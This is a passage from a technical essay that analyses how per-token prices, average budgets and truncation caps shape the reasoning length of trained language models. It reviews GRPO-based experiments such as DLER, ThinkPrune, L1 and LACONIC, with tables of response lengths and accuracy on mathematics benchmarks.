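Next, return to the original mix and make each success worth 100 instead of 1, with the token price unchanged. For a success worth $v$, a price $p$, and a curve with ceiling $a$ and scale $\tau$, the priced agent's best length is

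$$n^* = \tau \ln \frac{v\,a}{p\,\tau}$$

as long as the logarithm is positive; otherwise it gives up. Use on hard tasks rises to about 11,980 tokens and use on easy tasks to about 1,700. The capped agent can't go beyond 1,777 however much a success is worth. The average-budget agent doesn't change either, because making every success more valuable raises its shadow price in the same proportion.

| Situation | Price of 0.0001 | Average budget of 1,777 | Hard cap of 1,777 |
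|---|---|---|---|
| Half easy, half hard | 782 and 2,773 | 782 and 2,773 | 1,777 and 1,777 |
| All easy | 782 | 1,777 | 1,777 |
| All hard | 2,773 | 1,777 | 1,777 |
| Half and half, success worth 100 | 1,700 and 11,980 | 782 and 2,773 | 1,777 and 1,777 |

The priced agent's extra spending is reasonable given the price and the value of success. On a hard task, another 9,210 tokens cost 0.92 and raise the chance of success by almost 20 percentage points, which is now worth nearly 20. But if the stakes rose another hundredfold, the agent would spend another 9,210 tokens to raise its chance of success by only a fifth of a percentage point. A price that seems strict on ordinary tasks does little to limit spending when success is valuable enough.

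Under an average budget, if the value of a hard success rises to 100 while that of an easy one stays at 1, the agent spends no tokens on easy tasks and 3,555 on each hard one. It does this because the first token on an easy task now adds less value than the last token on a hard one.

An agent trained under a price learns to spend tokens in proportion to how much they help, with no ceiling on the total. The capped agent uses its whole allowance under the assumptions that more tokens always help, that it controls exactly how many it uses, and that it knows the cap.

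### When more tokens stop helping

In the example, using more tokens always raises the chance of success, if only slightly. Suppose instead that the chance of success on an easy task rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the first 600 tokens and then stays at 1. Under the cap, the agent then has no reason to prefer 600 tokens to 1,777, but even a tiny price on tokens makes 600 the better choice.

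Such plateaus occur in practice. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), raising an agent's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4% and used an extra 0.99 million tokens. Going from high to maximum used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable gain, and 81% of those additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome did not change. An average budget can also go partly unused on a plateau. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics, where DeepSeek-V3 was already about 95% accurate, their policy used an average of 1.68 answers per question whether the budget was 2 or 3.

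*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) argues that a fixed price has the opposite fault, because it always makes a model stop before its accuracy has levelled off. This is true when the gain from extra tokens shrinks gradually. In the original example, the price lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones, compared with working indefinitely. But on the straight-line task, each token up to 600 adds about 0.0017 to the chance of success, 17 times its price, so the agent stops exactly where the plateau begins and the price doesn't reduce its success rate.

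*The Halt Vector* (2026) provides some evidence from interrupting a model's reasoning on competition problems and forcing it to answer. At a point around 1,650 tokens, its answers were right 86% of the time, compared with 16% without any reasoning. Training with a length penalty didn't move this point and only trimmed the reasoning after it. A price should cut that later reasoning first because it adds least. But the paper attributes the result to a weakness in training, where a single reward for a response of about 5,000 tokens gives the model little information about when to stop.

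### Aiming below the cap

A capped agent needs a safety margin because the length of its attempts varies, and the best margin depends on the task. Suppose the agent in the original example aims for a target length, and the actual length $N$ varies around it with a standard deviation of 100 tokens. If the cap is $B$, the agent should choose the target that maximises the expected value of $q(N)$, with attempts where $N > B$ counted as zero.

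With a cap of 1,777 tokens, the best aim is about 1,560 on hard tasks and 1,410 on easy ones. Aiming higher improves the answer but makes truncation more likely. The agent leaves a wider margin below the cap on easy tasks because it has more to lose, since its answer is almost certainly right, and because the last few hundred tokens would hardly improve that answer. On hard tasks it accepts a 1.5% chance of being cut off.

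A capped agent can therefore use fewer tokens on easy tasks than on hard ones without having learned that tokens are worth saving. If the cap rises to 4,000 tokens, the best length for the agent to aim for on easy tasks rises to about 3,420, and if it could control its length perfectly, the margin below the cap would disappear. But in practice, using more tokens on an easy task when the cap rises brings so little gain that the agent might never learn to do it in training.

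### A cap the agent cannot see

The risk of being cut off can do much more if the developer draws a new cap for every episode and doesn't reveal it. Let $F(n)$ be the probability that the cap is below $n$. If an interrupted attempt earns nothing, the agent should maximise

$$q(n)\,(1 - F(n))$$

With $f$ as the density of $F$, the best length satisfies

$$q'(n) = q(n)\,\frac{f(n)}{1 - F(n)}$$

The right-hand side takes the place of the price. It is the probability that the cap falls at the next token, given that it hasn't yet, multiplied by the probability that the agent already has a correct answer, which it would lose if the cap fell there.

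If a hidden cap is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4,000 tokens, the equation gives about 579 tokens on easy tasks and 1,584 on hard ones. Under a known cap of 2,000, the average of that range, the agent would use 2,000 on both. The implied price at the stopping point is about 0.00028 per token on easy tasks and 0.00018 on hard ones, so the hidden cap is stricter on tasks the agent has probably solved.

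This implied price differs from an ordinary one in two ways. It starts at zero, because an agent without an answer loses nothing by being cut off, so it has no incentive to give up at once. It also grows in proportion to the value of success. If a correct answer is worth 100 instead of 1, the gain from continuing and the loss from being cut off are both 100 times larger, so the best point to stop stays the same. A hidden cap therefore restrains an agent even when the stakes are high.

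If the cap is drawn uniformly between 0 and 4,000 tokens, the agent's expected reward is $q(n)(1 - n/4000)$. A developer could create the same incentive without interrupting the agent by rewarding each correct answer in proportion to the unused share of a 4,000-token budget, similar to the bonus in *One Policy, Any Budget*. The random cap works only if it is hidden from the agent, because an agent that knew the cap in each episode would go back to using all of it.

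AnytimeReasoner is a training method of roughly this kind. In *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They cut each chain of thought at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, asked the model for an answer at each cut, and averaged the scores, weighting each by how likely its budget was. The model's thinking became clearly shorter than under GRPO with the same 8,000-token maximum, even though the reward contained no length penalty. Accuracy also rose, whereas the length penalties they tried reduced accuracy and made training unstable.

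The incentive differs slightly from the one in the formula, because an interrupted chain of thought still earns a reward if the model can extract the right answer from it. An agent that has already found the answer loses no reward by continuing to 8,000 tokens. The method rewards finding the answer early, which doesn't strictly require stopping early. Qi and colleagues argue that the pressure to be right as soon as possible makes the model favour short correct responses. This is plausible, but an agent with the success curves in the example would have no reason to stop before the maximum.

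A later paper, *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026), criticises AnytimeReasoner for drawing budgets from a fixed distribution that doesn't adapt as the model improves. But a fixed distribution may be an advantage for teaching restraint, because if the developer keeps adjusting the caps to the model's current abilities, the implied price changes too, as it does under an average budget.

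### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

Economists have long debated whether to regulate pollution by taxing it or by limiting it. The best-known answer comes from the economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, published in 1974. A regulator who knows all the costs and benefits can reach the same result either way. Weitzman considers one who has to fix a tax or a limit in advance, without knowing how expensive it will be for firms to clean up. The firms do know, and they respond to a tax by cleaning up until the next unit costs as much as the tax. The expected advantage of the price over the quantity is approximately

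$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\,C''^2}\,(B'' + C'')$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the regulator's uncertainty about the marginal cost of cleaning up, $C''$ is how steeply that marginal cost rises, and $B''$, normally negative, is how steeply the marginal benefit of cleaner air falls. The price is better when the marginal benefit is flatter than the marginal cost. Where the damage jumps at some threshold, a firm limit is safer. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights: offering a price per flight and hoping that enough aircraft turn up would be reckless.

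In a token budget, the developer corresponds to the regulator and the agent to the firm, since the agent finds out how hard each task is. Saving tokens corresponds to cleaning up, and the agent gives up some success to do it. If the developer pays the same amount for each token, the benefit of saving one is constant, so $B''$ is zero and a price works better than a cap. In the two-task example, success minus the cost of tokens is 0.61 under the price and 0.56 under the best possible hard cap, which is about 1,430 tokens. A cap makes more sense if the harm rises suddenly, for instance when a response fills the available memory or misses a deadline. Weitzman also finds that the case for prices strengthens as the number of independent producers grows, because a single price shifts the work to those who can do it most cheaply. A varied stream of tasks strengthens the case for a price in the same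 way.

Prices also carry a greater risk of extreme mistakes. When marginal costs are nearly flat, a small error in the price greatly changes how much the agent uses. In the example, raising the price from 0.0001 to 0.0004 makes the agent give up on all hard tasks, and at 0.005 it gives up on easy ones too. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* reports a similar collapse in training. Under two settings of an explicit length penalty, the model kept shortening its responses until accuracy reached zero. The paper concludes that hard constraints are fundamentally better than penalties. Two failed settings are too little evidence for such a general claim, but they show that a badly chosen price can be worse than a badly chosen cap.

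Weitzman's result is about efficiency while a tax or limit is in force. It compares expected benefits and costs, and it assumes that firms cut pollution because doing so is profitable. It doesn't cover what firms would do after the tax ended, so it can't show whether an agent trained under a price would keep saving tokens once they were free.

On efficiency alone, there is no need to choose between a price and a cap. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, notes that a price combined with limits on quantity can always do at least as well as either alone, since each is a special case of the combination. With a price of 0.0001 and a hard cap of 4,000 tokens, the agent in the example still uses 782 and 2,773 tokens on ordinary tasks. If success becomes 100 times as valuable, it uses about 1,700 tokens on easy tasks and stops at 4,000 on hard ones, where it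 would have used 11,980 under the price alone.

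## What lengths models settle at under a truncation cap

In the worked example, an agent that knows its cap spends almost all of it on easy and hard tasks alike. Reasoning models trained with truncation mostly stop well short of the cap. Their average response length on a mathematics benchmark is often between a third and two thirds of the cap, and they write much more on hard problems than on easy ones. In some experiments, though, the average on hard problems rises far above the training cap when the model is allowed longer responses.

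### How a cutoff changes what a model learns

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem under a cap of 4,000 tokens. Three reach the right answer, after 1,800, 2,600 and 3,500 tokens, and score 1. Two finish with wrong answers and score 0. The other three reach the cap before finishing, so the training program stops them and scores them 0 too. The average reward is 0.375. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get each response's advantage, which is its weight in training. The advantage is about +1.3 for each correct response and about −0.8 for each of the others.

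The response of 1,800 tokens gets the same advantage as the one of 3,500, so the reward doesn't favour brevity among correct responses. The pressure comes from the responses that ran out of room. A wordy style of reasoning overruns more often than a terse one, so it wins less often. If correctness doesn't depend on length, the expected reward is

$$q \cdot P(N \le B)$$

where $q$ is the chance that a finished response is right, $N$ is its length and $B$ is the cap. Writing less pays only to the extent that it raises the chance of finishing in time, so the pressure fades once nearly every response fits.

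Groups with identical rewards, which provide no training signal, also become more common as the model improves. With 16 responses per group and a probability $s$ that each one succeeds, the share of groups with mixed results is $1 - s^{16} - (1-s)^{16}$, which is 81% when $s$ is 0.9 and 15% when $s$ is 0.99. But dividing by the standard deviation gives each failure more weight when failures are rare. If eight of the 16 responses fail, each failure has an advantage of −1, compared with −3.9 if only one fails. This could keep a model shortening its responses long after overruns become uncommon.

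GRPO's original formula also affects response length, because it averages each response's contribution over its tokens. In a group with mixed results, each token of a correct 500-token response gets six times the weight of a token in a correct 3,000-token response. The end marker is one of those tokens, so training reinforces stopping at 500 tokens six times as strongly as stopping at 3,000. This favours shorter correct answers even though the reward has no length term. Responses that hit the cap are the longest in their group, so they receive the smallest penalty per token. The averaging should therefore shorten responses to problems the model mostly solves, and it may lengthen responses to problems the model mostly fails.

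### Average lengths under three caps

Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open reasoning model, under caps of 8,192, 6,144 and 4,096 tokens. The table shows average response lengths in tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems that the model mostly solves, and on AIME, a much harder American contest. The last two columns average over four mathematics benchmarks, including these two.

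| Training cap | MATH-500 | AIME | Four benchmarks | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5,042 | 15,956 | 10,177 | 56.9 |
| 8,192 | 1,795 | 4,465 | 2,915 | 55.3 |
| 6,144 | 1,351 | 2,821 | 2,009 | 52.3 |
| 4,096 | 1,054 | 2,481 | 1,646 | 49.4 |

Average response lengths across the four benchmarks are between 33% and 40% of the cap, but the cap still cut off more than 45% of responses early in training and more than 10% after 200 steps. It mostly affected hard problems. Over 75% of the original model's AIME responses ran past 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% of its MATH-500 responses. Under the tightest cap, AIME accuracy fell from 28.9% to 19.2% and MATH-500 accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.7%.

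Responses can be short on average and still overrun the cap often if their lengths vary widely. If lengths follow a lognormal distribution in which most responses are between half and twice the median length, about 5% would overrun even with an average at 40% of the cap. The safety margin in the worked example was much narrower because lengths there had a standard deviation of only 100 tokens.

This kind of spread also helps explain how lengths respond to the cap. If a model's response lengths vary by a constant ratio, the margin it needs below the cap grows in proportion to the cap. Halving the cap from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens reduced the average length by 41% on MATH-500 and 44% on AIME. The model trained under the larger cap also solved 4.1 percentage points more of the MATH-500 problems, so the extra tokens it used on these fairly easy problems were not all wasted.

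A larger model's outputs kept more of their original length. Under a cap of 8,192 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3,598 tokens, and its accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 72.2%.

### Lowering the cap in steps

A cap far below a model's usual length cuts off nearly every response at first, so in many groups every response scores zero. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by training first under a cap of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000, with the current limit stated in the prompt. At each stage, it keeps the version of the model with the shortest responses among those that lose no more than a tenth of the original accuracy on two earlier AIME contests. The final lengths therefore depend on this selection rule as well as on the cap.

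The trained models were then tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained directly under a 2,000-token cap averaged 7,574 tokens on AIME, almost four times the cap. Training the same model in three stages reduced this to 5,631 and slightly raised average accuracy across four benchmarks, from 56.9% to 57.4%. On MATH-500, the staged version averaged 1,938 tokens. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, still averaged 7,631 tokens on AIME after the same three stages, and its accuracy there fell from 78.8% to 72.5%.

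*LACONIC* separately tests the staged method on DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of the small model already trained further in mathematics. After training with the cap lowered to 2,000 tokens, the model averaged 4,598 tokens on AIME and 1,802 on MATH when allowed 32,000. Hou and colleagues report 5,301 and 1,881 for the same model, so both teams found the same pattern.

Hou and colleagues take the long AIME responses as a good sign, because the models can still reason at length when a problem is difficult. But the models may write long responses to hard problems only because training didn't change that habit. If a model can't solve a problem in 2,000 tokens, all its responses score 0, and GRPO gives it no information about how long to spend on that problem.

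A few runaway responses could also account for much of the measured average of 5,301 tokens. If 90% of responses averaged 2,250 tokens and the other 10% ran to the 32,768-token limit, the overall average would be about 5,300. So the average doesn't show whether the model learned the cap for most of its responses or writes about 5,000 tokens on every AIME problem and hasn't learned the cap at all.

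The staged version of the small model trained only on contest mathematics, but its responses were also shorter on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They averaged 4,639 tokens instead of 10,072, with slightly higher accuracy.

### A model that grows back into its budget

The most detailed account of truncation training is *DLER* (2025), by Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA. They argue that truncation had a poor reputation because researchers combined it with poorly chosen training algorithms. The team trained distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem, each capped at 4,000 tokens. They then changed the algorithm one part at a time.

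Plain GRPO shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses, but its AIME accuracy kept falling. The paper attributes this to noise in the rewards. A tighter cap makes scores vary more within a group, and GRPO divides by an estimate of that variation based on only 16 responses. When the researchers instead divided by the spread across the whole batch of 512 problems, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended around 3 points above plain GRPO for roughly the same number of tokens. Because length hardly changed, GRPO's heavy penalty for an isolated overrun is probably not what keeps average lengths so low.

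Next they loosened clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of a token. Tokens that reach the limit drop out of the update. These were about 1% of tokens, but many were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Raising the upper limit kept them in the update and stopped the model's choices from becoming too predictable. Even so, average length stalled near 2,000 tokens, half the cap.

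The final change was to discard every problem whose 16 responses all succeeded or all failed, and draw new problems until the batch was full. At the start of training, all 16 responses failed on nearly half the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 succeeded on nearly 40% of problems. With these problems filtered out, average length fell quickly, then climbed again until the model was making full use of its 4,000 tokens. The authors consider this a success and the earlier plateau a poor local optimum.

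They attribute the plateau to easy problems coming to dominate the batches, which made the model overfit to short answers. But a group of responses with identical rewards shouldn't change the model, so this explanation needs another step. The new normalisation may provide it, because it also subtracts the batch's average advantage. If that average is taken over tokens, as the paper's notation suggests, long failures count most and make it negative. Subtracting it then gives every response in an all-correct group a small positive advantage, so training would reinforce the short answers the model already writes on easy problems.

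This result seems to weaken the case for caps. In the authors' view, the model that used half its allowance had been badly trained rather than taught restraint, and better training raised its response length back towards the cap. But the increase may also have another cause. The filter removes problems as the model masters them, so the remaining ones are harder and need longer responses. The average response length in the training batches would therefore rise even if the model spent the same amount as before on each problem.

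Tests on fixed benchmarks avoid this complication. With 32,000 tokens available, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2,405 tokens across five benchmarks, down from 7,747 before training, and its accuracy rose slightly on all five. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 2,466. Even on AIME, both models used fewer tokens on average than the training cap, unlike Hou and colleagues' models.

### One cap, four outcomes

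Four experiments trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model under caps of about 4,000 tokens. One is a comparison run in *LACONIC* that used ordinary GRPO with no length penalty and, apparently, the same 4,000-token limit as the paper's own method. Before this training, the model averaged 15,200 to 17,000 tokens on AIME across the four papers and scored 29% to 30%, so the tests are roughly comparable.

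| Training run | MATH, tokens | AIME, tokens | AIME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues | 1,054 | 2,481 | 19.2 |
| Liu, Dong and colleagues | 1,652 | 3,551 | 34.4 |
| Hou and colleagues, 4,000 only | 2,709 | 8,301 | 29.0 |
| *LACONIC*, ordinary GRPO | 2,403 | 9,090 | 25.8 |

Average length on AIME differs almost fourfold between runs with nearly the same cap, so the cap alone doesn't determine the length a model settles at. The algorithm, the choice of problems and when training stopped evidently matter at least as much. For instance, Hou and colleagues used 2,470 training problems, while Liu, Dong and colleagues used about 40,000.

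The first two rows also show that a model can settle at a short average length even when longer responses would earn more reward. The model that averaged 2,481 tokens on AIME had room for more, and a model trained with another recipe used about 1,000 more tokens and solved many more problems. The first model's short responses are therefore weak evidence that caps teach a model to use only what it needs.

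### Telling a pile-up from a cutoff

An average can't show whether responses cluster at the cap. Under a cap of 4,000 tokens, an average of 2,400 could come from responses that are all close to 2,400, or from half at 800 and half at 4,000. A histogram would distinguish the two, but it would still need to separate responses that finish just under the cap from those cut off by it, because both fall in the rightmost bars.

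Truncation alone can make many responses end exactly at the cap. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) reports how Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems under different token limits. With 256 tokens, 59.2% of responses hit the limit and accuracy was 52%. With 512 tokens, only 3.0% hit it and accuracy was 92%. A histogram of response lengths under the shorter limit would have a tall spike at 256 because many of the model's normal answers were longer than that, not because it tended to use all the tokens it was allowed.

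On hard problems, a model's response lengths may already form two clusters before any training with a cap. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection...*, ran the 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on 200 AIME problems with a ceiling of 10,000 tokens. It finished 56.5% of them, using about 4,100 tokens on average, and 96.5% of those answers were right. It was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens on the other 43.5%, where accuracy was 11.5%. The overall average is about 6,670 tokens, which is typical of neither group. This model had no training on budgets, so a spike at the ceiling is not evidence of what models learn from caps.

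Many responses that reach a very high cap are stuck in a loop. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) collected 45,000 responses to MATH-500 problems from three models with a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 responses reached it. In 25 of these, the last 4,096 tokens were an exactly repeating passage, and in four cases a single token repeated. For each model, 99% of responses ended before 23,000 tokens, so there was no cluster near the cap, as expected when models have far more room than they need.

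Loops are much more common in some settings. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) plots the distribution of reasoning lengths for seven open models on programming tasks, with a budget of 32,000 tokens. On some of the harder tasks, more than half of a model's responses used up the whole budget without producing any code. Of the responses that overflowed this way, 94% contained a loop of at least three repetitions. Among responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens but did finish, 99% had no such loop. Long reasoning is therefore not a sign of looping, and responses that hit the limit are a poor guide to how a model that isn't stuck in a loop spends its budget. The models always chose the most probable next token, which may have encouraged repetition.

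A real pile-up consists of responses that reach an answer just below the cap and move when the cap moves. Models can learn this behaviour if the reward gives them a reason. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without any answer key. It earned reward for correct formatting and for length. In the normal version, the length reward peaked at half the maximum and then fell. In one variant, it kept rising all the way to the maximum:

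$$R = 1 - (1 - x)^2$$

where $x$ is the length as a share of the limit. Responses then quickly grew towards the limit, and some ran into it and were truncated. Training can therefore push lengths up to a boundary, at least when every extra token raises the reward. Under a correctness reward, an extra token on an easy problem adds almost nothing, and GRPO has little to work with.

The truncation experiments mainly report average lengths, so responses to particular problems may still cluster near the cap. A direct test would plot the lengths of only finished responses, one benchmark at a time, for the same model trained under two different caps. A cluster that moved with the cap while accuracy stayed the same would be saturation.

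### How models respond to a limit without budget training

Models can respond somewhat to a stated token allowance before any training on budgets. Verma asked two models to keep their reasoning on grade-school problems within 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens, but did not enforce the limit.

| Tokens requested | Qwen3-8B used | Qwen3-30B-A3B used |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

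Both models overshot the smallest request and fell well short of the largest. Verma concludes that they move towards a length that the problem determines. That fits the larger model better. When the request quadrupled, the larger model's use rose by 42% and its accuracy stayed between 94% and 97%, while Qwen3-8B's use rose by 70% and its accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.3%.

This is a mild case of saturation by the tests for it, because use rises with the allowance but accuracy doesn't, though use remains far below the largest request. It matters as a baseline because a capped model that writes more when its prompt mentions a larger limit may not have learned to do so from the cap. Requests also control length less well when models reason for longer. When Twist and colleagues asked their seven models to spend no more than 8,000 tokens on reasoning, the share of responses above that level fell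 substantially for only one, from 36% to 22%.

### Truncation compared with other length penalties

If models learned to waste tokens under caps and to save them under other length penalties, the models trained with other penalties should reach the same accuracy with fewer tokens. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this by applying their full training recipe to the 7-billion-parameter model with four different length rewards, each aimed at 4,000 tokens. One was truncation. Another changed smoothly with distance from the target, following a cosine curve. The third was L1-Max. The fourth was LASER, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues had proposed and which gives a bonus to correct responses within a target length.

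With the better recipe, the penalties no longer differed in efficiency. Each balanced accuracy and length differently, but all fell along roughly the same curve. LASER also did better with this recipe than in its originally released models. The comparison suggests that some of the advantages earlier papers claimed for their rewards came from differences in the rest of the training. Truncation also took the least compute to train, because generation can stop at the cap, while L1-Max and LASER need the full response.

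Hou and colleagues got a similar result on the smaller model when they compared staged caps with a reward that penalises responses for being long relative to others in their group. The staged caps produced an average of 3,574 tokens across four benchmarks, against about 4,150 for the penalty, with equal or slightly higher accuracy on each. *LACONIC* reports that its average budget beat staged caps on both accuracy and length when applied to DeepScaleR-1.5B. Both comparisons were run to support the researchers' own methods, and the differences are small enough that the choice of settings could explain them.

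These results don't settle the choice between caps and a fixed penalty per token, because the four-way comparison didn't include such a penalty. LASER gives the same bonus to every correct response below its target length, so, like truncation, it gives no incentive to use 600 tokens instead of 3,900. The comparison also measured only average length and accuracy on mathematics. Two models can match on both even if one uses tokens evenly and the other uses fewer on easy problems and more on hard ones.

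### Which problems bring a model close to its cap

The individual benchmark results are more informative than the overall average. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's output lengths before and after training with the full *DLER* recipe, tested with 32,000 tokens available. Minerva has university-level science and mathematics questions, AMC is an easier contest than AIME, and OlympiadBench has olympiad problems.

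| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of the 4,000 cap | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3,999 | 1,634 | 41% | 94.2 |
| Minerva | 5,199 | 2,058 | 51% | 53.9 |
| AMC | 7,461 | 2,512 | 63% | 84.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 8,837 | 2,592 | 65% | 60.5 |
| AIME | 13,241 | 3,230 | 81% | 55.6 |

The model's responses are half as long on MATH as on AIME, whereas a model that always wrote up to the cap would have about the same length in every row. It therefore passes part of the test that holds the cap fixed and makes the problem easier. But it adjusts less than it did before training, when its AIME responses were 3.3 times as long as its MATH responses. The benchmarks kept the same order by response length, and the new lengths follow the original ones more closely than they follow difficulty. Minerva has the lowest accuracy in the table but uses one of the smallest shares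 of the cap, so frequent failure is not enough to bring a model up to its limit.

On AIME, incorrect responses come closer to the cap than correct ones. Liu, Dong and colleagues split each response into steps at blank lines. After training, correct responses averaged 108 steps of 29 tokens and incorrect ones 131 steps of 30 tokens, or roughly 3,100 and 3,900 tokens. These estimates are a little high, since the same method gives about 3,400 tokens overall and the measured average was 3,230. Before training, incorrect responses averaged 736 steps, three times as many as correct ones.

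This is close to the theory's prediction that a model in doubt should search until just before the cap and then submit a guess, because a guess is sometimes right and a truncated response almost never is. But a few very long responses could be raising the average for incorrect ones, so most of them may not end near 4,000 tokens.

The prediction fits badly on MATH, where the model solves nearly everything and stops at 41% of the cap. To test whether it could use fewer tokens, the researchers trained it for another 150 steps, with a 2,000-token cap on problems it answered correctly at least half the time and the original 4,000-token cap on the rest. Average length across the five benchmarks fell by 10% for the larger model (the paper reports 11 to 12%) and by 15% for the smaller one.

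On MATH, the larger model's average fell from 1,634 to 1,481 tokens while accuracy stayed at 94.2%, so the original cap had left some waste in responses well below the limit. On AIME, length fell by 11% even though many of the problems are hard enough to qualify for the looser cap, and accuracy slipped from 55.6% to 53.9%. Pressure to be brief on easy problems seems to have carried over to difficult ones, where the extra tokens could still have helped.

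## Length targets, average budgets and per-token prices in training

Truncation gives a model no reward for stopping at 600 tokens instead of 3,900. Other training methods make length matter below the limit too. Length penalties can teach models to write much less on easy problems, but they have also ruined accuracy in several experiments. Average budgets are more stable, but models tend to use them up.

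### The same model under a target and a ceiling

L1 comes close to a direct test, because Aggarwal and Welleck trained one small model under two rewards that treat unused tokens in opposite ways. They started from DeepScaleR-1.5B and added a request to each mathematics problem to think for a given number of tokens, $T$, drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They trained L1-Exact for 700 steps with the length target

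$$r = c - 0.0003\,|n - T|$$

They then trained L1-Exact for another 120 steps with a reward that treats $T$ as a maximum. The result is L1-Max:

$$r = c \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(T - n) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 if it uses exactly the maximum, more if it is shorter, and less if it is longer.

L1-Exact's reward makes saturation the best policy. In the two-task example, an agent with any target above about 575 tokens should write exactly the target on both easy and hard tasks. Each token up to the target raises the reward by 0.0003, plus any gain from a higher chance of success, while each token past it lowers the reward by 0.0003, which outweighs that gain.

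Liu, Zhao and colleagues later compared the two methods on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | L1-Exact, tokens | L1-Max, tokens | L1-Exact, accuracy (%) | L1-Max, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3,734 | 1,912 | 82.6 | 83.5 |
| Minerva | 3,755 | 1,701 | 28.7 | 28.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 3,987 | 2,334 | 44.9 | 44.8 |
| AIME | 4,138 | 2,979 | 22.0 | 25.1 |

L1-Max used about half as many tokens as L1-Exact on MATH without losing accuracy, so roughly half of L1-Exact's tokens there were unnecessary. L1-Max also used 56% more tokens on AIME than on MATH, while L1-Exact used only 11% more. The two models have the same base model and training data, so the change of reward is the obvious explanation.

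The comparison is confounded, though, because L1-Max had 120 more training steps. These might explain its small lead in accuracy, but they probably don't explain the difference in length, because another 500 steps with the length target made L1-Exact match requested lengths more closely. A length target is also harsher than a hard cap because it penalises stopping early. L1-Exact therefore shows what a model learns when training rewards padding, whereas a hard cap only permits it.

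A more serious problem is that L1-Max may have barely penalized token use. Its reward stops rising once a response is $0.5/\alpha$ tokens shorter than the maximum. If $\alpha$ is 0.0003, as in L1-Exact, that distance is 1,667 tokens. But Liu, Zhou and colleagues, who reproduced the method, give $\alpha$ as 0.01 for L1-Max, which reduces the distance to 50 tokens and makes the reward almost a hard cap. Their version still averaged only 875 tokens on MATH-500 and 1,718 on AIME with a maximum of 4,096. The reward was flat over nearly that whole range, so something else must have kept the responses short, perhaps training with many different maximum lengths. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, L1-Max is better evidence that models don't always use all the tokens they are allowed than that per-token penalties teach them to use fewer.

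The contrast is weaker on a larger model. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen3-8B, L1-Exact averaged between 800 and 1,637 tokens depending on the benchmark, and L1-Max between 759 and 1,936. If L1-Exact had fully learned its length target, its averages would have been nearly equal across benchmarks.

L1-Exact also matches the target length less closely outside mathematics. Aggarwal and Welleck report that its average length missed the request by 3% in mathematics, 21% on GPQA and a set of law-school admission questions (LSAT), and 41% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These averages understate the typical error because overshoots and undershoots cancel. In mathematics, the typical error was about 18%. The extra 500 steps roughly halved the errors outside mathematics, to 11% and 24%. The largest errors on MMLU came with requests for long responses, where the extra tokens were of little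 use.

In *LACONIC*'s tests on the same three subjects, L1-Max used more tokens than L1-Exact, the reverse of their order in mathematics. L1-Max averaged 1,652 tokens with 31.3% accuracy, and L1-Exact averaged 1,205 tokens with 28.3% accuracy.

### An average budget in practice

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained the same base model with an average budget. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the reward in LACONIC is

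$$r = c - \lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{n - \bar B}{\bar B},\ 0\right)$$

A response loses $\lambda/\bar B$ for each token above the budget and nothing for tokens below it. After each batch, the training program compares the mean length $\bar n$ with the budget and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \text{clip}\!\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar n}{\bar B} - 1\right),\ 0,\ \Lambda\right), \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\bar B}{L_{\max} - \bar B}$$

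Here $L_{\max}$ is a hard cap of 4,000 tokens on each training response. The ceiling $\Lambda$ prevents a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, for example, $\Lambda$ is 1, so a correct answer of 4,000 tokens still scores at least 0.

The researchers trained models on about 40,000 competition problems for 300 steps with each of four budgets, then tested the models with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

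| Training | Four benchmarks, tokens | MATH, tokens | AIME, tokens | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
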